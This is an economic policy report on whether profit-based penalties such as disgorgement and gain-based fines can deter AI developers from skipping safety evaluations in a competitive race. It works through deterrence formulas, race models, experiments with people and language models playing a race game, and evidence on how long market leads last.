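# Can profit-based penalties offset the payoff from cutting safety corners in a race?

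## What profit-based penalties are and when they work

A profit-based penalty is a sanction based on how much the violator gained, regardless of the harm it caused. Regulators use such penalties in securities, antitrust and pollution law, and the same reasoning may apply to AI developers. A developer that skips a safety evaluation (a pre-release test for dangerous abilities or behaviour) reaches the market sooner. It may also keep a first-mover advantage, the extra market share or profit a firm keeps because it released before its rivals. If the law could take away that whole gain, skipping the evaluation would no longer be worth it.

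Developers do cut testing short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given testers just days to assess its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The model being tested in 2025 was o3, and the newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. GPT-4's testers found concerning capabilities only after two months (TechBriefly, 2025), so a test that ended within a week would probably have missed them.

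All of these accounts rely on one newspaper's unnamed sources, so they amount to one piece of evidence. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) has since reported on a third-party review which found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives told worried employees that tests had to move as fast as possible so that models could come out on time, though that complaint concerned how securely OpenAI ran its tests, not how long they lasted. In August 2026, however, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model named Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a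 model specifically over cyber concerns. Developers therefore sometimes accept delay, but it is hard to tell from outside how often they refuse it.

The incentive to refuse is easier to see. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes a prisoner's dilemma: every firm might prefer a slower race, but a firm that shifts money and computing power to safety on its own risks losing ground to rivals that don't. Formal race models point the same way, among them one in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, where each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter. A penalty would have to change the sum for the single firm. (It also presupposes a legal duty to evaluate, which is a matter for AI statutes.)

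### One violation, four penalties

Suppose a developer skips a $5 million evaluation and releases its model early. Including the $5 million it saved, it earns $200 million more than it would have by complying. The model then causes $1 billion in damage to other people.

Disgorgement is an order to hand over only the profit from a violation. A firm that made $200 million from the violation pays $200 million and ends up where lawful conduct would have left it.

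A gain-based fine starts from the same $200 million and may multiply it, so the firm would pay $400 million at twice the gain and $600 million at three times. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the example of US racketeering law, which allows a fine of up to twice the gross profits or other proceeds of the offence. Proceeds are a looser measure than gain, since a firm may have had costs or earned some of the money lawfully.

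A harm-based penalty depends only on the damage, so the firm pays $1 billion. If the same untested model had happened to hurt nobody, the penalty would be zero and the firm would keep its $200 million.

Another option is to tie fines to revenue, so that they follow neither the gain nor the harm. If the fine is 5% of yearly revenue, a developer that takes in $2 billion a year pays $100 million, and one that takes in $20 billion pays $1 billion for the same violation. When a law uses the percentage only as a maximum, it is called a turnover cap. Revenue-based fines are attractive because anyone can read revenue off a firm's accounts. Scaling fines to the offender's means is an old idea. Jeremy Bentham wanted each fine to be a fixed share of the offender's fortune. The economist Gary Becker rejected this proposal in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), arguing that a fine should depend on the harm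 and not on the offender's income.

### Becker's condition

Becker's essay assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit is higher than what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. He meant this to cover white-collar violations as well as burglary, and it describes firms better than burglars.

Write G for the gain from the violation, F for the penalty and p for the detection probability, the chance that someone both discovers the violation and punishes it. With probability p the firm keeps G and pays F. Otherwise it keeps G and pays nothing. Its expected profit from the violation is therefore

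p × (G − F) + (1 − p) × G = G − p × F.

For a firm that cares only about the average outcome, the violation stops paying once

p × F ≥ G, or equivalently F ≥ G / p.

G has to be the counterfactual gain, meaning the firm's actual profit minus the profit it would have made had it complied. Using total profit from the model would overstate the gain, because the firm would still have sold something if it had complied.

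If a firm gains $200 million by cutting safety corners and has a 25% chance of being punished, the penalty has to reach $800 million to offset the gain. On average, the firm gains $200 million three times in four and loses $600 million the fourth time, after paying the penalty, so it breaks even. Because the firm is indifferent at $800 million, the penalty should in practice be a little higher.

The penalty multiple, 1/p, is the number by which an authority must multiply the gain to make up for violations that go unpunished. It is 2 if the authority punishes half of all violations, 4 if it punishes a quarter, and 20 if it punishes one in twenty. In the example, a multiple of 20 would mean a penalty of $4 billion.

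| Penalty in the example | Sum | Firm's expected profit from skipping, punishment certain | The same, 25% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement | $200m | $0 | $150m |
| Gain-based fine, three times the gain | $600m | −$400m | $50m |
| Gain-based fine, four times the gain | $800m | −$600m | $0 |
| Harm-based penalty | $1,000m | −$800m | −$50m |
| 5% of revenue, firm with $2bn a year | $100m | $100m | $175m |

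Disgorgement deters a firm only if punishment is certain, and then only barely, because the firm loses nothing beyond what it gained. A firm that gains $200 million by skipping safety work gives up that gain if it is caught and keeps it otherwise, so even at a 90% chance of punishment, skipping the work is worth $20 million on average. In terms of Becker's formula, disgorgement sets the penalty F equal to the gain G, so the expected penalty p × F is less than G whenever the probability of punishment p is below 1.

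Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an act that brings a gain of $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 in harm. If the law steps in only when harm occurs, making the violator give up the gain creates an expected penalty of $50, which is too little to deter the act. Making the violator pay for the harm raises the expected penalty to $250, which is enough. Most skipped AI evaluations may well lead to no visible accident, so an authority that investigated only after accidents would detect very few of them, even with competent investigators. It could detect more by punishing the skipped test itself.

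Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to keep p low and make F enormous, because catching people costs money and fines cost almost nothing. But he notes that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is very high. Firms can also run out of money. Friedman, writing about liability for catastrophes, calls this the judgment-proof problem (a party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay all it owes), and it also applies to multiplied fines. If the firm in the example can pay at most $500 million, its expected penalty at a 25% chance of punishment is $125 million, whether the nominal fine is $800 million or $8 billion.

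The penalty needed also depends on the firm's attitude to risk. A cautious firm would turn down a gamble that breaks even on average, so somewhat less than $800 million would deter it, while a firm that likes risk would need a larger penalty. Becker inferred from the crime statistics of his day that felons leaned towards risk, because the chance of conviction deterred them more than the severity of the sentence. A developer in a winner-take-all market, where one firm ends up with nearly all the customers or profit, may lean the same way if second place means closing down. This is speculation, but it suggests treating 1/p as a minimum.

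### What a firm gains by skipping an evaluation

The $200 million has three parts, some of which a court could determine much more easily than others.

The avoided cost is the money the firm saved by not running the evaluation, here $5 million. In Polinsky and Shavell's opening example, where someone fails to take a $1,000 precaution, the avoided cost is the entire gain. In a race, it can be the smallest part of the gain.

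The violation also gives the firm a head start, the time it gained by reaching the market earlier than it lawfully could have. If the evaluation would have taken three months, and the firm made $20 million a month in extra profit while it was the only seller, the head start was worth $60 million.

The remaining $135 million comes from lasting market share. Some customers who signed up during those three months stay after the rivals arrive, perhaps because they have built their software around the model or don't bother to switch. Part of this profit would come after the judgment, so a court would have to forecast it. Some of the advantage may never become profit from customers. Friedman lists preferential access to capital, along with disproportionate market share, among the plausible rewards of being first. A developer that lost money on every user during its head start might have no early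 profit to hand over, but might still have used those users to raise billions from investors.

### Four conditions for deterrence

Becker's formula takes the gain and the detection probability as given, but a regulator has to work them out. A profit-based penalty can deter a firm in a race only if the gain can be measured and traced to the violation, the authority is likely to catch the violation, and the penalty is large enough to cover the lasting lead as well as the first profits.

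Disgorgement sets the penalty equal to the violator's estimated gain, so even a small underestimate leaves the violation profitable. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an act brings $1,000 and the court puts the gain at $950. A violator who foresees the error will commit the act to keep the remaining $50, whether the harm to others is $2,000 or $200,000. At the scale of the AI example, a 5% underestimate leaves the firm $10 million. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that harm is generally a safer basis for a penalty than gain, and pollution regulators have had to face this dispute in practice. They do allow that adding a margin to the estimated gain would make an underestimate rarely matter.

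To trace a firm's gain to the violation, an authority has to estimate what would have happened if the firm had run the test. The model might have passed after three months, in which case the gain is the profit from releasing it three months early. The test might instead have found a fault that took a year to fix, which would make the gain larger, or a danger that ruled out release, which would make the gain the model's entire profit. Because the firm skipped the test, there are no results to show which would have happened. The authority could run the test afterwards, but it would still have to guess how quickly the firm's engineers would have dealt with the result. It would also have to separate customers who came because the model was early from those who came because it was good.

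Violations are hard to catch because a missing test leaves little trace outside the company. The public learned about OpenAI's shortened testing because eight people talked to a newspaper. Bentham's rule, which Becker quotes, was that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker accepts it where the authority cannot change the odds of conviction. An AI regulator that depends on leaks is roughly in that position, and has to set its penalty multiple high enough to make up for the violations it misses without knowing how many there are.

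A penalty that meets the other conditions can still fail to deter if it leaves out the value of the lasting lead. Suppose a court can prove the $5 million in avoided cost and the $60 million from the head start, but regards the $135 million from later market share as too speculative to count. Disgorgement then takes $65 million and leaves the firm $135 million ahead even if punishment is certain. Multiplying the penalty to account for a lower chance of punishment doesn't close this gap. At a 25% chance, the court multiplies by four and imposes $260 million, but the firm's expected payment is still $65 million, and skipping the evaluation is still worth $135 million. Becker's condition requires a penalty of $800 million, more than twelve times the gain the court could prove.

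## A release race between two firms, with a penalty added

In the example of the skipped $5 million evaluation, the gain was a fixed $200 million. In a race, what a firm gains by releasing early depends on whether its rival does the same, so we need a model with at least two firms to see whether a penalty can work. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents one simple enough to work through by hand.

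### The race without a penalty

Two identical firms each have a new AI technology, and each chooses between releasing it now and testing it first. A firm that tests can release in the second period. The technology is unsafe with probability λ. An unsafe technology causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released, and the firm then pays a liability L and withdraws it. Choi and colleagues set a monopolist's one-period profit from a safe technology at 1 and measure other amounts relative to it. Second-period profit has a weight δ, which can be above 1 to represent a second period longer than the first.

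When both firms are on the market, they split the profit or the liability equally, unless one of them released alone in the first period. That firm has a first-mover advantage and keeps a share k of the market, more than half, after its rival arrives.

The general model allows for tests that miss dangers and for technologies that are only partly alike. The example below uses the simplest case, in which a test always finds the danger and the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. The values λ = 0.4, L = 2, δ = 3 and k = 0.8 are only illustrative, and the size of k for real language models is an empirical question.

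If both firms test, the technology turns out safe with probability 0.6, and each firm then earns 1.5, half of a second period worth 3. If the test finds a danger, neither firm releases and neither loses anything. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9.

If both firms rush and the technology is safe, each gets half the market in both periods, which is worth 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If the technology is unsafe, each pays 1, its half of the liability. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

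If one firm rushes alone and the technology is safe, it earns 1 in the first period and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 in the second. If the technology is unsafe, it pays the whole liability of 2. Its average payoff is 0.6 × 3.4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.24. The rival that waited earns 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 in the second period if the technology is safe and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

| Firm's average profit | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
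|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Firm rushes | 1.24 | 0.80 |
| Gain from rushing | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up with 0.8 instead of the 0.9 they would have had if both had tested. The public fares worse than the firms, because the chance that an unsafe model reaches the market rises from zero to 40%.

Choi and colleagues split the gain from rushing into two parts. What a firm alone on the market could expect from one period of untested release is

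Es = (1 − λ) − λL = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2,

and the value of the extra market share that an early firm keeps is

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(k − ½) = 3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

A firm gains Es + Ep by rushing if its rival tests, and Es/2 + Ep if its rival also rushes, because the two firms then share the early loss. When Ep is greater than the size of the early loss (0.2 here), a firm is better off rushing whatever its rival does. When Ep is between half the loss and the full loss, a firm is better off rushing only if its rival does. Choi and colleagues describe this kind of race as driven by the fear of missing out.

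This example is a hard case for a regulator. With δ = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, Ep drops to 0.18, and a firm would rush only if it expected its rival to. With δ = 3, rushing is the better choice whether or not the rival rushes, as long as k is above about 0.61.

Higher liability could also end the race. L would have to rise from 2 to about 4.2 before a firm with a rushing rival preferred to test, and this works only if firms can pay. Choi and colleagues recommend setting L at D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is the benefit to consumers. This aligns the two firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm is still tempted to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest shrinking the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If that isn't enough, they think direct regulation such as the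 EU AI Act may be warranted.

### Taking the early profit

Choi and colleagues' model has no fine and no disgorgement in it. The penalties that follow are this report's own extension.

Suppose the law requires a test before release, and an authority takes profit from any firm that skips it. The authority has profit to take only if the technology turns out to be safe. If it is unsafe, the firm pays only its liability, as before.

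The simplest penalty takes whatever the firm earned in the first period, when it should have been testing. We assume for now that the authority catches every violation. A firm that rushed alone loses its early profit of 1 whenever the technology is safe, or 0.6 on average, so its gain of 0.34 becomes a loss of 0.26. But if both firms rushed, each had only half of the early market, so the authority takes 0.5 from each when the technology is safe, or 0.3 on average. Rushing still gains 0.44 − 0.3 = 0.14.

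With the authority's penalty in place, each firm does best by copying the other. Neither gains by switching alone, whether both are testing or both are rushing, even though each averages only 0.5 after the penalty when both rush. Before the penalty, the firms were certain to race, but now they race only if each fears being left behind by the other.

The rule fails to deter a firm whose rival rushes because early profit is only part of the reason to rush. A firm that waits while its rival rushes gets a fifth of the later market instead of half, and the penalty doesn't change that. If the later market mattered less, removing the early profit would be enough. In the example, the penalty deters rushing whether the rival rushes or waits, as long as δ is below about 2.2.

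Which of the two outcomes the firms reach may depend on how quickly each can see what the other is doing, which matters a lot in the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's work on a similar problem. Their *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms developing a technology so risky that each wants to stop only if the other does. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, they can end up racing forever, because neither can count on the other to follow its example in time. Faster news doesn't always help, though. It also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first, and when the firms only partly trust each other, this can rule out the outcome in which both stop early. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing and restraint can also both be equilibria, and restraint is harder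 to sustain when firms hide their capabilities until deployment. An authority that promptly published which models had passed their tests might therefore do some good even without a larger fine.

### Taking the whole gain

Under a stricter rule, the authority takes everything the firm gained by rushing, including profit from the later market share. It calculates this gain by comparing what the firm earned with what it would have earned if it had tested and the rival had acted the same way.

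If the technology was safe, a firm that rushed alone earned 3.4 instead of the 1.5 it would have earned by testing, so rushing gained it 1.9. If both firms rushed, each earned 2.0 instead of the 0.6 it would have earned by testing and releasing late, so rushing also gained each firm 1.4. Of that 1.4, 0.5 was early profit and 0.9 came from later market share that the firm would otherwise have lost.

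The technology is safe 60% of the time. If the authority catches every violation, the penalty averages 1.14 for a firm that rushed alone and 0.84 for a firm whose rival rushed too. With a detection probability p, the average profit from rushing is

0.34 − 1.14p if the rival tests, and

0.44 − 0.84p if the rival rushes.

Testing becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 30% if the rival tests, or about 52% if the rival rushes. Between those values, each firm again does best by copying the other. Above 52%, both firms test.

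Disgorgement works here with a 52% chance of catching a violator, though it failed even at 90% in the example of the skipped evaluation. This is because the $200 million was a sure gain, while rushing in this race is a gamble. Against a rushing rival, a firm that rushes has a 60% chance of gaining 1.4 and a 40% chance of losing 1, for an average gain of 0.44. When the authority catches a firm, it takes any winnings but leaves the firm to bear any loss. If it instead charged each violator it caught the average gain of 0.44, whether the firm won or lost, it would again have to catch everyone.

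At a detection probability of 25%, a fine equal to the gain is too small to deter rushing. The fine has to be about 1.2 times the gain to deter a firm whose rival tests, and about 2.1 times the gain if the rival rushes, since 0.44 / (0.25 × 0.84) ≈ 2.1. Becker's condition suggested the usual multiple of 1/p, which would be four and more than enough here if the authority measures the gain correctly.

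Here, p is only the chance of catching a firm whose untested model did no harm, because only such a firm has a gain for the penalty to take away. If the authority investigated only after accidents, p would be zero.

### The choice of counterfactual

Suppose that both firms rushed, the technology was safe, and the authority caught them both. A court compares what each firm earned with what it would have earned if everyone had obeyed the law. Both firms would then have tested and earned 1.5 each. They actually earned 2.0 each, so the court takes 0.5 from each. The penalty averages 0.3, and a firm still gains 0.14 by rushing, even though every violation is punished.

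The result is the same as when the authority takes only the early profit. Each firm has half of the later market whether both rush or both test, so the later market does not affect the court's comparison, even though the fear of losing it is why a firm would follow a rushing rival.

Each firm decides only on its own release, so neither could choose between those two worlds. With a rival that was going to rush anyway, a firm got 2.0 by rushing and would have got 0.6 by not rushing. To deter the firm, the penalty has to cover that difference of 1.4. The counterfactual should therefore change only the conduct of the firm on trial.

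A court that also took the risk into account would find even less profit to take away. Before anyone knows whether the technology is safe, each firm's expected payoff is 0.8 if both rush and 0.9 if both test. The firms could correctly argue that the race had made them poorer on average, so they had no gain to hand over.

| What the authority takes if the technology is safe | Gain left, rival tests | Gain left, rival rushes | Detection needed to deter in both cases |
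|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 0.44 | – |
| First-period profit | −0.26 | 0.14 | impossible |
| Whole gain, given what the rival did | −0.80 | −0.40 | about 52% |
| Whole gain, compared with both firms testing | −0.80 | 0.14 | impossible |

(The middle columns assume certain detection.)

The court's approach has some merit. The law is meant to produce a market in which every firm tests, and it is strange for one firm's penalty to rise because another firm also broke the law. If the court took 1.4 from each firm, it would take 2.8 from an industry whose total profit rose by only 1.0, from 3.0 to 4.0. Each firm would have earned 0.9 of its 1.4 in a lawful market. A remedy limited to the profit from a violation may not allow the court to take that much.

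A gain-based fine gives the court more flexibility. If the court keeps comparing against a fully lawful market, it can make up the shortfall by multiplying its figure by about 1.5 when detection is certain and by about 5.9 when detection is 25%. But it has to know that the larger multiple corrects for both the low figure and imperfect detection. At 25% detection, applying the usual multiple of four to the court's figure of 0.5 would still leave rushing profitable when the rival also rushes.

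The authority can also make the same mistake through ignorance. If it has caught one firm and doesn't know that the other also skipped its test, it will assume that the other behaved lawfully and again arrive at 0.5. To calculate one violator's gain correctly, it has to find out what the competitors did as well.

### Sanctions in other race models

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two developers over many rounds. In each round, each developer acts safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and advances the developer by one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and advances it by s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers divide a benefit b in proportion to their speed.

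| Developer's payoff per round | Rival acts safely | Rival acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Acts safely | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Acts unsafely | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a safe developer earns 1.0 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, so it earns more within a round whatever its rival does. Whoever finishes first also wins a large prize B, but a winner that ignored safety may lose everything. Han and colleagues call the probability of this loss the risk.

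If the prize is large enough, only speed and risk matter. Two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, so as a pair they do better unless the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s. Developers in the model tend to copy whoever is doing well, and safe work spreads by itself only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, all the developers would be better off working safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Han and colleagues see a case for intervention only in this range.

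Their sanction takes away speed instead of money. A safe developer slows down a rival that acted unsafely in the previous round, for instance by reporting it or refusing to work with it, and loses some of its own speed by doing so. If the sanction is strong enough to stop the offender completely, developers that punish can displace unsafe ones across the whole middle range, even when punishing slows them as much as it slows the offender. Weaker sanctions help in part of the range.

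Where the risk is below 0.33, however, an effective sanction suppresses fast work that would have left the developers better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards for safe developers avoid this problem, but in the middle range they are usually no better than punishment, and often worse. They do better only when they slow the giver substantially and speed up the recipient much more. The disaster in this model hurts only the developer that took the risk, so the public might still want to stop a race that is harmless in the model.

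Choi and colleagues find a similar limit when tests are unreliable. A firm may then wait for its rival to release first and learn from what happens, and both can release later than is best for them jointly. A penalty on early release would lengthen that delay.

Han and colleagues also tested a penalty close to disgorgement, in which an authority catches unsafe developers with some probability in each round and takes everything they earned in that round. The results stayed the same. In their main example, the benefit is 4 per round, while the prize, spread over an average race, is worth 100 per round, so losing several rounds' earnings is a small loss for a developer. Taking only the first-period profit in the two-firm race has the same weakness, although the two models rest on quite different assumptions.

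*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares a tax with other policies. In its model, which Qi describes as preliminary, a firm's product gets better and safer the longer the firm works on it, but the first firm to release takes the larger share of the market. When that share is 70%, both firms release at time 0.38, while the best time for society would be 2.64. A tax equal to the harm from each release delays release to 0.78 and closes 54% of the gap in welfare. The firms still release far too early because the tax doesn't remove the motive to be first. A minimum quality standard delays release to 2.64, because no firm can get ahead by releasing before it meets the standard.

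In Qi's example, nearly all of the welfare loss comes from the contest to be first, and almost none from the firms' indifference to harm. If the firms could credibly commit to the date a monopolist would choose, they would release at 2.40. Welfare would then be 0.702, compared with 0.705 at the best date and −0.587 with no policy. This is encouraging for a penalty on the profit from being first, although Qi doesn't model one. Qi also assumes that firms obey the quality standard, but in practice a regulator would need some penalty to make them.

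In Qi's model, a compulsory waiting period is worse than no waiting period. Firms must announce that their model is finished, stop working on it, and wait before releasing it, so they race to announce. With a wait of 0.19, they announce at 0.19 and release at 0.38 as before, but their model is less developed, and welfare falls from −0.587 to −1.144. This result depends on firms having to stop development during the wait. If they can keep improving their model, the delay makes the model better. A penalty for releasing before a set period ends could therefore backfire if development is frozen, but a penalty for releasing without passing a test would not.

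### Races with more than two firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the University of Chicago model, in which firms turn to speed as rivals enter. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, firms can expect to profit from reaching AGI when there are few of them, but above a critical number they keep racing even though they expect to lose by reaching it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the three researchers' own school, that this happens because a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

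Such a firm compares racing with staying out while the others race, and by that comparison it gains, even though it gains nothing compared with a world in which nobody races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related argument that if a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, its size cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even an enormous one deters nobody. A penalty avoids this problem as long as it falls only on the firm that broke the rule.

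If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, a fine large enough to drain a developer's resources could also leave it with less to spend on safety in the next round of the race. They find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but that the effect on danger depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, extra resources may make development safer, because a developer can spend more on both safety and speed. As Dziuda put it, "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". The team studied resources in general, not fines.

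Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of a race comes from competition for the commercial prize. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs complete this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. Labs hurry partly because they want the prize and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates.

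Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% if the chance is 25%. The contest's share is smaller when the other cause is removed first, so averaged over both orders it accounts for 65% and 44% of the gap, respectively. Gan takes the main inputs from a published scenario and assumes others, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be treated as estimates. But they are consistent with Qi's example, in which the reward for winning causes much of the harm.

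In Gan's model that reward comes at the end, and a lab's earnings from customers along the way don't affect its choice of speed. Confiscating early sales revenue would therefore not slow the labs down. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties or speed limit. In the model it doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before by going faster.

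### People and language models in a race game

These calculations assume that firms weigh average profits correctly. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people do in a similar position in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited participants online and paired them for a race with the payoffs given above, which were 1.0 and 0.6 per round for acting safely and 2.4 and 2.0 for acting unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

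The winner then risked losing everything, including what it had earned along the way. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds it had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The experimenters presented the loss as a setback in development, but financially it works like a penalty that takes all of a winner's earnings, with a detection probability of up to 90%.

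Even a penalty this severe doesn't quite stop a race that is already under way. If players never switch between safe and unsafe play, two safe players average 59 each. Against a safe rival, an unsafe player averages about 49 at the 60% maximum and 12 at the 90% maximum, so it does worse than if it had played safe. Against an unsafe rival, a safe player averages only 5.4 because it never wins the prize, while an unsafe player still averages 6.8 at the 90% maximum, so each player again does best by copying the other.

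The human participants behaved roughly as if they had noticed this. A theoretical model in which successful strategies spread predicted that unsafe choices would fall from 98.0% at the 60% maximum to 1.9% at the 90% maximum, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the two among participants. Participants made unsafe choices more often after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind, although these findings come from exploratory analyses. Their willingness to gamble in a separate task beforehand barely predicted how they raced. If company executives are like these participants, raising the odds of punishment may reduce unsafe choices less than the formulas suggest, and seeing rivals comply may reduce them more. However, people recruited online are a weak guide to how a company with lawyers and a board would behave, and the game had no regulator.

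Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. They recorded 60 sequences of play from each model, 420 in all, and compared them with 340 from the human experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
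| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The players differed in ways the averages don't show. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, both starting with both players acting safely. That model almost always acted unsafely when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it responded much more sharply than people did to the odds of losing everything. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its sequences fit none of the patterns.

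Telling a model to play the most risk-seeking executive instead of the most cautious one also raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and expected payoffs only 16.7% of the time. A player that can't calculate an expected payoff can't respond to an expected penalty as the formulas assume, so simulated races between language models are not yet good evidence about how firms would react to a fine.

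## How long a lead lasts in the market for language models

In the two-firm race, the firm that released early kept 80% of the later market, but that figure was only illustrative. Whether a penalty has to take a few months' profit or several years' worth depends on how much of the market a real developer keeps and for how long. The best evidence concerns businesses that buy access to models. In that market, individual models lose their lead within months, but a developer can stay ahead longer by replacing its own models. Much less is known about consumer chat apps.

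### Why a lead might last or fade

A developer that releases first starts collecting its users' prompts and corrections first. It can use them to improve the model, which attracts more users. Choi and colleagues, who modeled the two-firm race, call this a data feedback loop. They cite the economists Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the loop is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when extra data soon stops helping.

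Switching costs keep customers who might otherwise leave. An assistant that has learned someone's habits is more useful to that person than a new one, and a company that has built software around one model has to adapt and retest that software before moving to another.

Scale matters too, because frontier training costs are rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted the developers whose models were on sale through OpenRouter, a large online marketplace. The number selling closed models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms, stayed at ten from April to December 2025. By December, 75 developers offered open-weight models. Scale seems to protect the small group at the front, but any of its members could be the leader.

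Falling prices work against the leader. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a GPT-4-level model fell about a thousandfold in two years. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, puts the fall at around 90% in the first 16 months. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. The Toulouse paper's economic model predicts that customers who gain little from AI will move to the cheap models, while those who gain most will stay with the expensive ones.

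Developers of closed models usually compete by releasing a better model at about the same price. They rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. An early release therefore earns well only until a better model comes out, and the developer has to keep releasing models to hold its position.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that leads last months, not years. The paper argues against deregulating to win the race. Its figures are test scores, and customers may stay with a developer long after rivals match them.

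### Pioneers in other industries

*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, traced the advantages of entering a market first to technological leadership, early control of scarce assets and buyers' switching costs. It also said that followers can win because they can copy the pioneer's work cheaply, can wait until it is clear what customers want, and may adapt faster when the technology changes.

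Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tried to measure how often pioneers keep their markets. For *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), they traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using accounts written at the time. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the average pioneer's market share was about 10%. Firms that became leaders early in a category's growth did much better, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Earlier studies had found larger advantages for pioneers, partly because they surveyed only surviving firms.

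These results are a reason not to assume that being first secures a market. But Golder and Tellis studied firms that created new kinds of products, often years before anyone else. An AI developer that skips a safety evaluation releases a new version of an existing product a few weeks or months sooner. Evidence on how customers react to such releases is more useful here.

### Customers on API marketplaces

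Businesses usually use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it requests. They pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through a single API, so switching between them takes little work. Developers probably find it harder to keep customers on OpenRouter than almost anywhere else.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily usage figures for 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined usage around three major releases. Each time, use of the new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks, though it could keep growing slowly after that. A one-month lead is therefore long enough to win most of the customers who respond quickly to a release.

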